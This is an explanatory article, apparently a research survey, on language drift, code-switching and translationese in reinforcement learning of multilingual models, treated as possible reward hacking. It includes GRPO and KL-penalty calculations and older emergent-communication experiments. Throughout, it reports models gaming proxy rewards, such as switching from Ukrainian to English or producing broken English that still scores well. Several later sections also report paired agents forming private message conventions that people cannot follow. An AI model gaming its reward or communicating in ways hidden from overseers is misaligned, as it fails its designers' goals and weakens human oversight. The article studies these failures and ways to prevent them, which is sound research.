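# Language drift and code-switching as reward hacking in multilingual reinforcement learning

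## What do language drift, code-switching and reward hacking mean?

Language drift is an unintended change during training in the language a model writes in or in how it uses that language. It can appear when developers train a multilingual language model by reinforcement learning, which rewards some of the model's outputs over others. In one run from *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025), Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, was trained on school arithmetic problems in Ukrainian. As its score rose, it switched from working the problems out in Ukrainian to working them out in English. Whether that is a fault depends on what the trainers wanted and what they rewarded.

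### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

Training starts with a model that can already write, called the policy. The policy writes several responses to a prompt, such as an arithmetic problem. The responses differ because the policy picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. A grader gives each response a numerical score, called the reward. An update then adjusts the policy to make higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely, and the cycle repeats. In *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) drew eight responses per prompt and made 600 updates. They used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares the responses to one prompt with each other. A response's advantage is how much better or worse it scored than the others in its group, and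 it sets the direction and size of the update.

There are three main kinds of grader. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, typically whether the final answer matches the known one. A reward model is a separate model trained on people's preferences between responses so that it can score text that has no automatic check. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to score or compare responses. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* that a pass/fail check on the outcome does not constrain the reasoning that leads to it.

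Developers can also add reward terms together. Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, or 1.1 if enough of the reasoning was also in the target language (the language required by the user or task). A wrong answer received 0.1 in any language, and a response with a broken format or heavy repetition received 0.

### Four outcomes under one name

The simplest outcome is a full switch, in which the whole text moves to another language. This is usually the model's dominant language, the one best represented in its pre-training data, which for most models is English. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* gives an example in which the model responds entirely in English to a Japanese question about roses and dahlias in a vase. The response changes the dahlias to daisies, but its total of 15 flowers is correct.

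Code-switching means alternating between languages within one text. It is also called language mixing in papers on reasoning models. The term comes from linguistics, where it describes what multilingual people do in conversation, and it does not imply an error. Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, collected 14,000 pieces of model reasoning and found switches that a bilingual person would recognise, such as quoting the user's question in its original language. They call the dominant language of a mixed text its matrix language. For prompts in Arabic, Hindi and Thai, the matrix language was often Chinese. Li and colleagues read the Chinese reasoning of QwQ-32B-Preview, a 2024 model from Alibaba, and found English technical terms, stock phrases such as "wait a minute", and sometimes a complete switch to English when the model was stuck.

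*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) uses "code-switching" for natural alternation between languages and "language confusion" for erroneous switching, which can affect a whole response, a line or a single word. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply from counts of switches alone, because an English noun in a Korean sentence may be an error or the word a Korean engineer would use.

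Translationese is text in one language that carries the marks of translation from another. For example, a text can contain only German words and still read as slightly unnatural German. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) traces the term to work by Martin Gellerstam in 1986. *Lost in Literalism* (2025) gives an example in which a model translated "suffer night blindness" using a Chinese verb that matches "suffer" literally but that Chinese speakers do not normally use for an illness.

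Many of the marks of translation are too faint for a reader to notice. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to separate original from human-translated speeches in the European Parliament, then ran it on text that models had composed directly in German. It flagged 60.2% of the passages from Gemini 2.0 Flash and 37.6% of those from Llama 3.3 70B as translated. A native speaker who judged a small sample of single sentences flagged none of Gemini's. One of the classifier's strongest cues was the word *auch* ("also"), which is more common in original German than in translated German, a difference that readers can't detect from one sentence. The classifier also flagged some of the models' English, so it may partly be detecting general machine style or noise in the data.

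Finally, a text can keep its vocabulary and lose its sense. Research on communicating agents, in which models earn reward by making themselves understood to each other, uses "language drift" mainly for this. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review, defines drift as behaviour that degrades the grammar and meaning of a language the model has already learned, once reinforcement learning joins the supervised training. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, trained a speaker model to describe a picture so that a listener model could pick it out of two. They distinguish three forms:

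- Structural drift breaks the grammar, as in "it is camping camping".
- Semantic drift attaches words to the wrong things: one speaker wrote "tree" for the ground.
- Pragmatic drift leaves a sentence fluent and true but gives it a private meaning. One speaker offered "Mike has a hat" when Mike wore a hat in both pictures. A human could only guess, yet the listener model chose correctly, because the two models had trained together and settled on some further sense.

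The harm depends on where the text appears. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and users often do not see it. Much of the evidence on full switches and code-switching under reinforcement learning comes from this hidden reasoning. Both are harder to excuse in a final answer, where someone who asked in Arabic may have to read English. A translation can also come out in the wrong language or with source words left in it, but its characteristic fault is translationese, which the German passages show can also occur in ordinary answers. Researchers have documented lost meaning in messages between agents. It could in principle also occur in hidden reasoning, where no human has to follow the text, or in a fluent translation that no longer matches its source.

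### How researchers measure the language of a text

A measure has to fix the unit it judges and a way of telling that unit's language. These are the main ones in use:

| Measure | Definition | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Target word ratio | Words in the target language's script, divided by all words, with formulas removed | *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* |
| Code-mixing index | Words outside the text's most frequent language, divided by all words that belong to some language | Lin and Jurgens |
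| Integration index | Share of neighbouring word pairs whose languages differ | Lin and Jurgens |
| Line-level pass rate | Responses with every line in the target language, divided by all responses | Marchisio and colleagues |
| Step-level language consistency | Reasoning steps in the target language, divided by all steps that contain natural language | Wang and colleagues |

The choice of measure can change how common switching appears. For QwQ-32B-Preview, Li and colleagues found at least one switch in 77.4% of responses to Chinese mathematics problems, but only 4.28% of the tokens were in a language other than Chinese. The code-mixing index can also miss a complete switch to another language. A response with 80 Korean words and 20 English ones scores 0.2, as does one with 20 Korean and 80 English, and a response entirely in English scores 0.

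Counting words by script takes little compute and can detect English inside Thai, but it cannot separate languages that share a script. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* uses one range of character codes for all Cyrillic letters, so it would count Russian words in a Ukrainian response as Ukrainian. The method also counts headings like "Step 1" and names like Dijkstra as English, which helps explain why some models that kept to the target language still showed an English share of 15–20%. *Are you speaking my languages?* (2026) notes that 22 of the European Union's 24 official languages use the Latin script, but defends script checks as practical because an unfamiliar script is harder for a reader to understand than a foreign language in familiar letters.

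Papers also use the same name for different measures. *TLPO* (2026) defines "word pass rate" as the share of words whose characters all belong to the target language's character set. Marchisio and colleagues use the term for the share of responses in which no word fails, after excluding responses that contain a line in the wrong language. One stray word in a 200-word answer lowers that answer's pass rate by half a percentage point under the *TLPO* definition, but makes the whole answer fail under Marchisio and colleagues' definition.

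Language identification, the automatic detection of a text's language, can tell French from English, but it needs enough text. In *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026) tested GlotLID, a detector that covers more than 2,000 languages. It gave the correct language a mean probability of 0.98 on sentences and 0.31 on single words. Some words are shared by many languages, such as "ja", which exists in over ten. Closely related languages are also hard to tell apart, and Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) single out Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian in *OpenLID-v3*.

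A detector that returns one label for a whole response cannot report a mixture of languages. Wang and colleagues show a response to a Thai question in which the model mixes Thai, Chinese and English, often within a sentence. Their detector labelled the response Thai with a probability of 0.9999995.

Identifying the language of each step closes most of that gap. Wang and colleagues treat each line as a step, so a model could still put its English into one very long line and keep the other lines in Thai. When they checked their own model for this, its longest lines were longer than those of the rival methods in four of five languages, but a second language model detected mixing in at most 1.6% of those lines. Labeling single words introduces other errors. Lin and Jurgens used a language model to label each word and measured an accuracy of 0.933, so about one word in fifteen gets the wrong label,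 which is enough to create false switches in a long piece of reasoning.

None of these tools can detect translationese or lost meaning, because every word is in the right language. Detecting translationese requires native readers or a classifier like the one Valentini and colleagues used. To measure lost meaning, Lazaridou and colleagues scored a message's probability under an ordinary language model, as a measure of grammar, and under a model that is also given the picture, as a measure of literal meaning. They estimated private meaning from the gap between the listener model's success and a human listener's.

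### When drift counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward in a way that fails the designer's purpose. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call a measured reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward, and they proved that almost no useful reward meets that standard.

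Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a test that suits an actual training run. Write R for the true reward, which stands for what the designer wants, and J(π, R) for the average true reward that a policy π earns. The measured reward must first be a reasonable proxy, meaning that it correlates with R over the behaviour of the starting policy, π_base. Reward hacking has occurred if the policy that training produces from the proxy then does worse than the starting policy on the true reward:

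J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

Their clearest example is a traffic simulator. Average speed is a fair proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. A policy that maximised average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely but the cars on the ramps never arrived. In their language-model experiment, a large reward model represented the true goal and a smaller one was the proxy. Unrestrained training on the proxy lowered the true score from 16.37 to 9.16.

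A change in language counts as reward hacking if the measured reward rises and the model serves the designer's purpose less well than before training. The answer therefore depends on exactly what that purpose is. Wang and colleagues re-ran M-Thinker, a method that combines a language check on the whole response with an LLM judge, on a model with 4 billion parameters. On Thai mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 22.2% to 35.1% while the share of reasoning steps in Thai fell from 89.6% to 81.8%. If the designer wanted Thai reasoning for its own sake, that is reward hacking. But the share of responses that were both correct and at least 90% in Thai rose from 11.7% to 26.1%, which is an improvement for a designer who cared about that figure.

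An underspecified reward differs from reward hacking in that nobody stated the language requirement, so a model that switches to English breaks no rule. The inequality of Laidlaw and colleagues compares only outcomes, so telling the two apart also requires looking at what the designers asked for. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a division of faulty rewards into misweighting, ontological and scope errors. A reward with no language term is an extreme case of misweighting, because it gives zero weight to something the designer may care about. The Ukrainian run is a borderline case, because the researchers wanted Ukrainian reasoning and posed the problems in Ukrainian but rewarded only correct answers.

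### Three causes of drift

The same drift can have different causes. The model may be more capable in one language, such as English, and so succeed more often in it even under a fair check. The grader may score languages differently, for instance by giving a good Thai answer a lower score than the same answer in English. Or the grader may not check language at all, so a correct final number receives full marks regardless of the language of the text around it. The term cross-lingual reward covers any reward that applies in several languages but differs between them in accuracy, scale or how easy it is to obtain.

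A missing language check allows drift, but an ability gap, a biased grader or chance has to push the model toward another language. To test for an ability gap, one can pose the same problems in two languages and grade the answers automatically. To test for a biased grader, one can translate a response without changing its content and see whether the grade changes. To test for a missing check, one can submit a correct response in the wrong language. The causes are hardest to separate in lower-resource languages, which have comparatively little training text, because the shortage can weaken both the policy and the grader. They are easier to separate in the Ukrainian run because a sum is right or wrong in any language, which rules out a scoring bias. The remaining explanation is that the model was better at arithmetic in English and the reward did not check for Ukrainian.

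## How can a reward that never mentions language change a model's language?

A reward can change a policy's language if responses in one language score higher on average than responses in another, because an update reinforces a response's language along with its content. The strength of the effect depends on how the training algorithm turns rewards into updates, so this section uses one algorithm, GRPO, for its calculations. The calculations assume that each response is entirely in English or entirely in Ukrainian, and their groups and percentages are illustrative unless a named source reports them.

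### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, point out that the advantage stays the same if every reward in the group rises by the same amount, or if one positive number multiplies them all. If all the rewards are equal, they set the advantage to zero, and the group has no effect on the policy.

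An update applies a response's advantage to all of its tokens, so the tokens that set the language get the same credit as the tokens that contain the arithmetic. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* gives two responses to a Korean problem about the ages of two brothers. One is in Korean, and the other starts with "Let's break this down step by step" and continues in English. Both reach the correct total of 32 and earn full reward, so the update reinforces the English opening as much as the Korean one. A pair like this favours neither language, and the policy drifts only if responses in one language are correct more often.

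### A group in which English succeeds more often

Suppose a policy answers an arithmetic problem in Ukrainian eight times, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Two responses are in English, and both are correct. The other six are in Ukrainian, and two of them are correct.

| Responses | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, correct | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Ukrainian, correct | 2 | 1 | +1 |
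| Ukrainian, wrong | 4 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so correct responses get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones get −1. The English responses average +1, and the Ukrainian ones average −1/3 because two are correct and four are wrong. A correct Ukrainian response gets as much credit as a correct English one, but all the wrong answers are in Ukrainian, so on balance the update makes Ukrainian less likely.

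The policy now writes English slightly more often. Suppose that some updates later a group contains five English responses, all correct, and three Ukrainian ones, one of which is correct. The mean reward is now 0.75, which gives a correct response an advantage of +0.58 and a wrong one −1.73, so English responses average +0.58 and Ukrainian ones −0.96. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, gives the general rule for pass/fail rewards: if a fraction s of the responses is correct, a correct one has an advantage of √((1−s)/s) and a wrong one −√(s/(1−s)). As English responses raise the group's success rate, each remaining Ukrainian error therefore counts more heavily against Ukrainian.

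An equation from Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describes how such updates compound. It applies to a simplified policy that makes a single choice between outcomes and trains in very small steps. With two languages and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, it becomes

d/dt log(p/(1−p)) = 2p(1−p)Δ

where p is the English share, t is training time and Δ is the gap in average reward between the languages. In the first group above, Δ is 1 − 1/3, or 2/3. The equation uses plain rewards. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the speed of the drift but not its direction.

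The factor p(1−p) is close to zero when almost every response is in one language, and it is largest at an even split. If Δ stays constant, the English share takes more than five times as long to go from 2% to 25% as it does to go from 25% to 75%. The policy would appear stable for a long time and then switch quickly. The Ukrainian run in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* followed this pattern, with most of the switch to English happening between steps 100 and 250. This is only weak evidence for the equation, because many training processes produce sudden changes.

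The same theory may explain why drift usually leads to the dominant language. Suppose a policy writes 10% of its responses in English, 5% in Russian and 85% in Ukrainian, and that its English and Russian responses are always correct while its Ukrainian ones are often wrong. Each English or Russian response has the same advantage, but there are twice as many English ones, so English receives twice the total reinforcement. The share of English therefore grows faster than the share of Russian, even though the two are equally accurate.

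### A small scoring bonus for English

The first group combined an ability gap with a reward that did not check the language. A biased grader can have a similar effect without any difference in ability. Suppose all eight responses are equally good, but the grader adds a small bonus b to the two in English. The mean rises by b/4, which leaves the English responses 0.75b above it and the Ukrainian ones 0.25b below it. The standard deviation is about 0.433b. The advantages are

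- English: 0.75b / 0.433b ≈ +1.73
- Ukrainian: −0.25b / 0.433b ≈ −0.58

The bonus b cancels, so the advantages are the same whether it is 0.5 or 0.001. The gap between the two languages is 2.31, compared with 1.33 in the first group, where English was three times as likely to give a correct answer. A tiny bias can therefore push the model towards English more strongly than a large difference in ability. Some implementations calculate the standard deviation with G − 1 instead of G, which changes the advantages to +1.62 and −0.54.

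This result holds only when the responses are otherwise tied, and other variation in the reward weakens it. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for English, and half the responses in each language are correct. The difference between right and wrong answers accounts for most of the standard deviation, which is about 0.5. English responses then have an average advantage of +0.15 and Ukrainian responses −0.05, less than a tenth of the earlier figures. The size of the bonus also matters again, and doubling it to 0.2 roughly doubles both averages. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proved that in any sum of rewards, the part that varies more has more influence on the advantage.

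A bonus therefore has the most influence on prompts where the policy always succeeds or always fails. Every response to such a prompt would otherwise receive the same reward, leaving the policy nothing to learn from the group, but the bonus produces a full-strength update based on language alone. This can also help a designer who wants the model to use a target language. With the language bonus of 0.1 that Wang and colleagues used, if a group had eight correct answers and only two were in the target language, those two would each receive an advantage of +1.73 under GRPO's formula.

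Developers can limit the amplification by having GRPO divide by the standard deviation or a fixed floor, whichever is larger. With a floor of 0.05, the value that Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) used in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, a bonus of 0.02 gives advantages of +0.3 and −0.1 in the tied group above. A bonus of 0.2 would still give +1.73 and −0.58, because its standard deviation of 0.087 is above the floor. The floor therefore weakens only very small biases. Developers can also subtract the mean without dividing, which makes every advantage proportional to the bonus.

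### When a scoring gap cancels

If every response in a group is in English, a constant bonus for English has no effect. It raises each reward by b and the mean by b, so the differences from the mean do not change, and neither does the standard deviation:

((rᵢ + b) − (mean + b)) / std = (rᵢ − mean) / std

A constant penalty on Ukrainian also has no effect when every response is in Ukrainian. If a grader marked every Ukrainian answer 0.2 lower than an equally good English one, a policy that always answered in Ukrainian would learn exactly what it would have learned from a fair grader. Higher scores on English prompts would not pull the Ukrainian answers towards English either, because GRPO never compares responses to different prompts. A scoring gap between languages matters only when the policy's language varies between responses to the same prompt.

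If the bonus grows with the number of English words, even small differences in the number of English terms can affect which Ukrainian responses in a group it favours. A grader can also be less accurate in Ukrainian, giving some good answers low scores and some bad ones high scores. These errors do not cancel, because they change the order of responses within the group. They make learning less reliable, but they can favour English only if some of the responses contain it.

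*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* tested the role of these comparisons by repeating the Ukrainian run with the same reward, but replacing any response in which at least half the words were English with a new sample. The resulting model wrote 88.0% of its words in Ukrainian, compared with 0.3% in the original run, but its accuracy was lower, at 63.8% compared with 70.9%. Since the reward had not changed, the English responses in the groups must have caused most of the drift.

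How often groups mix languages depends on the policy and the group size. If 2% of responses are in English, about 15% of groups of eight contain at least one English response. Mixed groups become rare again when the policy converges on one language. Raj and colleagues trained a model on tasks in English and eight Indian languages and sampled its responses at several points in training. The share of groups with answers in both Latin and Indian scripts fell from 1.7% at step 20 to 0.9% at step 30 and zero at step 40.

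This can make a switch hard to undo, because once a policy answers only in English, a bonus for Ukrainian has no Ukrainian responses to reinforce. Mroueh saw a similar limit on correctness when training a small model on school arithmetic. The model's success rate hardly changed on problems it had never solved before training.

### What a KL penalty does

Developers often add a KL penalty, a cost on moving the policy π away from a reference model π_ref, which is usually the policy as it was before training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the responses y that the policy writes. In the standard form, training maximises

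average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the best possible policy. The probabilities of all responses must add up to 1, so the derivation introduces a constant λ to enforce that condition. It then sets the derivative with respect to each response's probability to zero:

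r(y) − β(log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this form to control theory work by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and notes that research on language models largely rediscovered it. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), interprets it as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence.

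Suppose the reference model writes English 2% of the time, and English responses score 0.2 higher than Ukrainian ones but are otherwise equal. The formula multiplies the odds of English, 2 to 98, by exp(0.2/β):

| β | Factor on the odds of English | English share at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 13% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 53% |
| 0.04 | 148 | 75% |

Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 squares the factor, so a modest change in β can determine whether English remains an exception. A bonus applied to every response would multiply all the probabilities by the same factor, which would cancel, as the bonus does in the advantage.

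GRPO gives the penalty less weight than this table implies. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning, explains that GRPO adds the penalty to the training loss, not to the reward. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore enlarges the scoring gap but not the penalty. If right and wrong answers keep the standard deviation at 0.5, a gap of 0.2 becomes 0.4. With an ordinary KL penalty, β = 0.1 then leads to an English share of 53%, the same as the table gives for β = 0.05.

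If only language changes the reward, the penalty restrains the policy even less. Vojnovic and Yun worked out where GRPO settles with two possible answers, very large groups and no limit on the size of an update. Their analysis uses GRPO's own version of the penalty, which behaves somewhat differently from the standard one. The higher-scoring answer ends up with a probability of at least 1/(1+β²), however small its lead. At β = 0.1, that is about 99%. They give 0.04 as the default β in TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library, and suggest that at such values the reward may largely override the reference model.

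An ability gap has a more limited effect on the standard optimum. With pass/fail rewards, the formula multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, whatever its language. At small β, wrong responses almost disappear and the correct ones keep their original proportions. In the first worked group, two of the four correct responses were in English. If that group represents the reference model, the English share would rise only from 25% to 50%, because the ideal policy would keep the correct Ukrainian solutions and drop only the wrong ones.

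A real network may be unable to separate the two so precisely. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the ideal policy often cannot be reached, and that training with a small β then favours whichever reachable policy has the highest success rate, however far it is from the reference model. The paper predicts that these policies will concentrate on a few correct outputs. A switch to English could arise in the same way, since changing language may be easier to learn than avoiding particular mistakes in Ukrainian.

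The Ukrainian run fits this account. Before training, the model answered 53.8% of the test problems correctly and wrote 82.9% of its words in Ukrainian, so many of its correct solutions must have been largely in Ukrainian. An exact optimiser with even a small KL penalty would have kept producing those solutions, but after training only 0.3% of the model's words were Ukrainian.

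## What did research on communicating agents learn about language drift?

Researchers described language drift years before they used GRPO to train reasoning models. They found it in small models that earned reward by exchanging messages. Most of those messages drifted into broken or private English rather than into another language.

### Negotiating agents

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained models at Facebook to divide books, hats and balls by negotiating in English. Each model had its own values for the items, which its partner could not see, and its reward was the total value of the items it obtained. If the two models recorded different deals, both got nothing. The researchers first trained a model to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then improved it by reinforcement learning in conversations with a second model. When they updated both models,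 the messages diverged from human language. To prevent this, they kept the partner fixed and gave the learner one update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates.

The drifted messages became famous. The Saudi university KAUST (2017) reproduced an exchange in which one agent repeats variants of "balls have zero to me to me to me". The reward depended only on the deal, so the agents were not rewarded for keeping their messages readable. According to The Independent, the researchers ended the conversations because they wanted agents that could talk to people, though some reports suggested that Facebook had ended them in a panic.

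Keeping the partner model fixed kept the English usable but did not make the learner better at negotiating with people. Against the fixed model, the learner averaged 7.1 out of 10, compared with 5.4 for a model that only imitated people. Against people, it averaged 4.3, compared with the imitator's 4.7, because fewer of its negotiations ended in a deal. Lewis and colleagues noticed that the reward-trained models tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the fixed model than on humans.

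### The translation game

A negotiation has no correct message to compare the agents' messages with. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, designed a game that does. One agent translates a French sentence into English, and another translates that English into German. Both agents first learned their own language pair from translated talks. They then trained together on photo captions in French and German, without seeing the English versions. The second agent learned to predict the correct German sentence, and the first agent's reward was the log-probability that the second gave to that sentence:

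R = log p(German | message)

The researchers had kept the English captions, so they could measure drift directly with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation's wording matches a reference.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before the game | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second agent learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both learn, success reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
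| Success and image rewards | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Success and language-model rewards | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| All three rewards | 23.65 | 27.87 |

With the success reward alone, the German improved while the English score fell by more than half. For an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the first agent wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" five more times. The second agent still produced the German for "man". In one run the first agent used "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 captions. No training text linked the two words, so the agents had settled on this meaning during the game.

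The language-model reward added a term for how probable the message was as English:

R = log p(German | message) + β log p(message)

The added term depends only on the message, so it does not measure whether the message matches the French. In Lee and colleagues' example, "democracy is a political system" would score as well under the language model as a message about two elephants and a lion. The term also gives common words higher scores, so leaving out a less common adjective can raise the score. With this reward, the first agent's message about the old man became nearly grammatical but lost the word "black". On a separate test set, the share of reference determiners (words such as "the") that appeared in the messages rose from 57% to 72%, while the share of adjectives fell from 32% to 21%.

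The image reward came from a model that scores how well a sentence matches a photo, so a message that omits the black jacket should score lower. Adding this reward to the other two brought the adjectives back to 33% and raised the share of verbs from 18% to 26%. The researchers also found no more cases like "punk". The image reward did little without the language model, presumably because a sentence can mention the right things in broken English.

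The language model's training data mattered more than the pictures, however. The model in the table was trained on Wikipedia. Replacing it with one trained on photo captions gave an English BLEU of 25.05 without any image reward, compared with 23.65 for the Wikipedia model with images. Captions and images combined gave 26.24, still slightly below the score before the game.

### Measuring grammar, meaning and private conventions

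Lazaridou and colleagues compared structural, semantic and pragmatic drift across several speakers in their picture-guessing game. In the table, grammar and literal meaning are measured as log-probabilities, so lower numbers mean more structural or semantic drift. Pragmatic drift is suggested when a trained listener does better than people. Random guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

| Speaker | Grammar | Literal meaning | Trained listener | People |
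|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned only to write captions | −8.6 | −7.7 | 77% | 78% |
| Then trained on success | −442.0 | −279.6 | 82% | 62% |
| Same, with a KL penalty | −11.8 | −10.8 | 79% | 69% |
| Captioner frozen, reward trains only the choice among its sentences | −10.0 | −8.6 | 83% | 86% |

The KL penalty prevented most of the damage to grammar and literal meaning, but people still understood the speaker trained with it less well than the original captioner. The best result with people came from leaving the captioner unchanged and using the reward only to choose among its 20 proposed sentences.

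Agents can still develop private conventions when the speaker only selects messages, though. In another test, the speaker could choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. When training changed only how the speaker chose, the trained listener succeeded 88% of the time and people succeeded 92% of the time. When training also adjusted the networks both agents used to process the pictures, the listener's success rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%. The agents had learned to signal to each other through the choice of caption in ways people could not follow.

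A listener that has stopped learning cannot adopt such a convention. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore repeated the training with a listener that had been trained on human captions and then fixed. For the speaker with a KL penalty, success with people rose from 69% to 75%. Another speaker, which also selected from a captioner's sentences, reached 93% with the fixed listener but 86% with people, so some of its success still depended on that listener's particular responses.

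### Seeded iterated learning

Images are not available for most tasks. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, proposed a method that needs neither images nor a separate language model. It borrows from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. The procedure starts with a trained sender and receiver, called the students, and repeats these steps:

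1. Copy the students to make a teacher sender and a teacher receiver.
2. Train the teachers together on the task for a limited time, during which their language may begin to drift.
3. Have the teacher sender write messages for many training examples, and train the student sender briefly to imitate them.
4. Freeze the student sender and train the student receiver to use its messages.
5. Start the next round from these students.

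The short imitation stage is meant to filter out oddities in the teacher's messages, since a student with little time to learn should pick up the regular patterns more easily. In most rounds, the student's English was more probable under a language model than its teacher's. When the researchers stopped the procedure partway and continued with ordinary joint training, the English deteriorated quickly while the task score kept rising.

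The first test of seeded iterated learning used a Lewis game. The sender sees an object with five properties, each with five possible values, and sends one word for each property. The receiver has to reconstruct the object from those words. After initial training on only ten objects, both agents were about 65% accurate on new ones. Ordinary joint training improved both the task score and the sender's use of the original words, but the task score ended higher, so the receiver had learned to interpret some wrong words correctly. Seeded iterated learning achieved the highest scores on both measures. It worked best with a moderate period of teacher training, because after a long one the students learn from a teacher that has already drifted.

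In the translation game, joint training raised German BLEU from 15.68 to 27.11 but cut English BLEU from 29.39 to 14.5. This training didn't use reinforcement learning. It passed error signals from the German agent back through the message, so optimising for success can cause drift under other algorithms too. Seeded iterated learning reached a German BLEU of 28.29 and kept English BLEU at 29.4.

A simpler method, which continued training on the original translation data alongside the game, came close, scoring 27.35 in German and 29.73 in English. When Lu and colleagues asked 22 people to compare translations, the participants clearly preferred both methods to ordinary joint training, but the differences between the two methods were not statistically significant.

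The result was also hard to reproduce. Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, reran seeded iterated learning with larger networks and reinforcement learning. After they tuned the method extensively and corresponded with the original researchers, it scored 28.2 in German and 27.3 in English, while plain reinforcement learning scored 33.2 and 29.6. The method may depend on the original networks or training algorithm.

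### Training on several tasks

A private meaning is less useful if a listener has to work with several speakers that have different goals. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, proved a version of this idea for a very small game. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue" to an executor, which presses a button. The correct button is red for the triangle and blue for the square. Let θ_I be the probability that the instructor sends "push red" for the triangle and "push blue" for the square, and θ_E the probability that the executor presses the button named in the message. Training on the reward changes them at the rates

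dθ_I/dt = θ_E − ½ and dθ_E/dt = θ_I − ½

Adding the equations shows that θ_I + θ_E moves further from 1, whichever side it starts on. Suppose the executor follows the normal meaning 70% of the time and the instructor picks the right message only 20% of the time. The sum is 0.9, so both probabilities eventually fall to zero. The instructor then always sends the wrong colour, the executor always presses the opposite button, and they earn full reward.

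Now add a second task in which the correct buttons are reversed, so "push red" is the wrong message for the triangle. This task has its own instructor, but both tasks share the executor. The instructors start out choosing messages in the same way, so θ_I1 and θ_I2, their probabilities of sending "push red" for the triangle and "push blue" for the square, are equal at first. The executor's probability now changes at the rate

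dθ_E/dt = (θ_I1 − ½) + (½ − θ_I2)

This is zero at the start because the instructors are identical. Meanwhile, each instructor adapts to how the executor already interprets the words. An executor that starts above one half therefore ends up following the normal meaning every time, however poor the instructors were. The proof covers only this two-message game and instructors with the same starting point.

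Jacob and colleagues then tested the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which an instructor model issues commands such as "attack with dragon" and an executor model controls the units. Both models first learned from human games and then trained on wins and losses. One executor trained with a single instructor under the original rules. Another trained on three versions of the rules, with a separate instructor for each. Under the original rules, the first executor won 65.7% of its games and the second won 76.5%. When each was paired with an instructor that only imitated people, their win rates fell to 48.4% and 60.7%. Because the drops are similar, the results are clearer evidence that the second executor played better than that it stayed more faithful to human usage.

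The executors' actions are better evidence. The researchers commanded each executor to build particular units and measured how often it built something else. Summed over the unit types, these error rates were 2.98 after training on one set of rules and 1.98 after training on three, so drift fell by a third. The meaning of "swordman" changed most. Spearmen are slightly stronger under the original rules, so an executor that built spearmen when commanded to build swordmen won more often.

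### From agents to preference training

Noukhovitch and colleagues argued that preference training, which is reinforcement learning against a reward model, suffers from the same problem as the communicating agents. They treated language drift as another name for reward hacking. Their method, Elastic Reset, keeps a running average of the policy's parameters. At set intervals, it replaces the policy with this average and resets the average to the original model. The average lags behind the policy, so it keeps much of what the policy has learned but has drifted less.

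They began with the translation game. Their networks were larger than those in earlier studies, so the scores are comparable only with each other:

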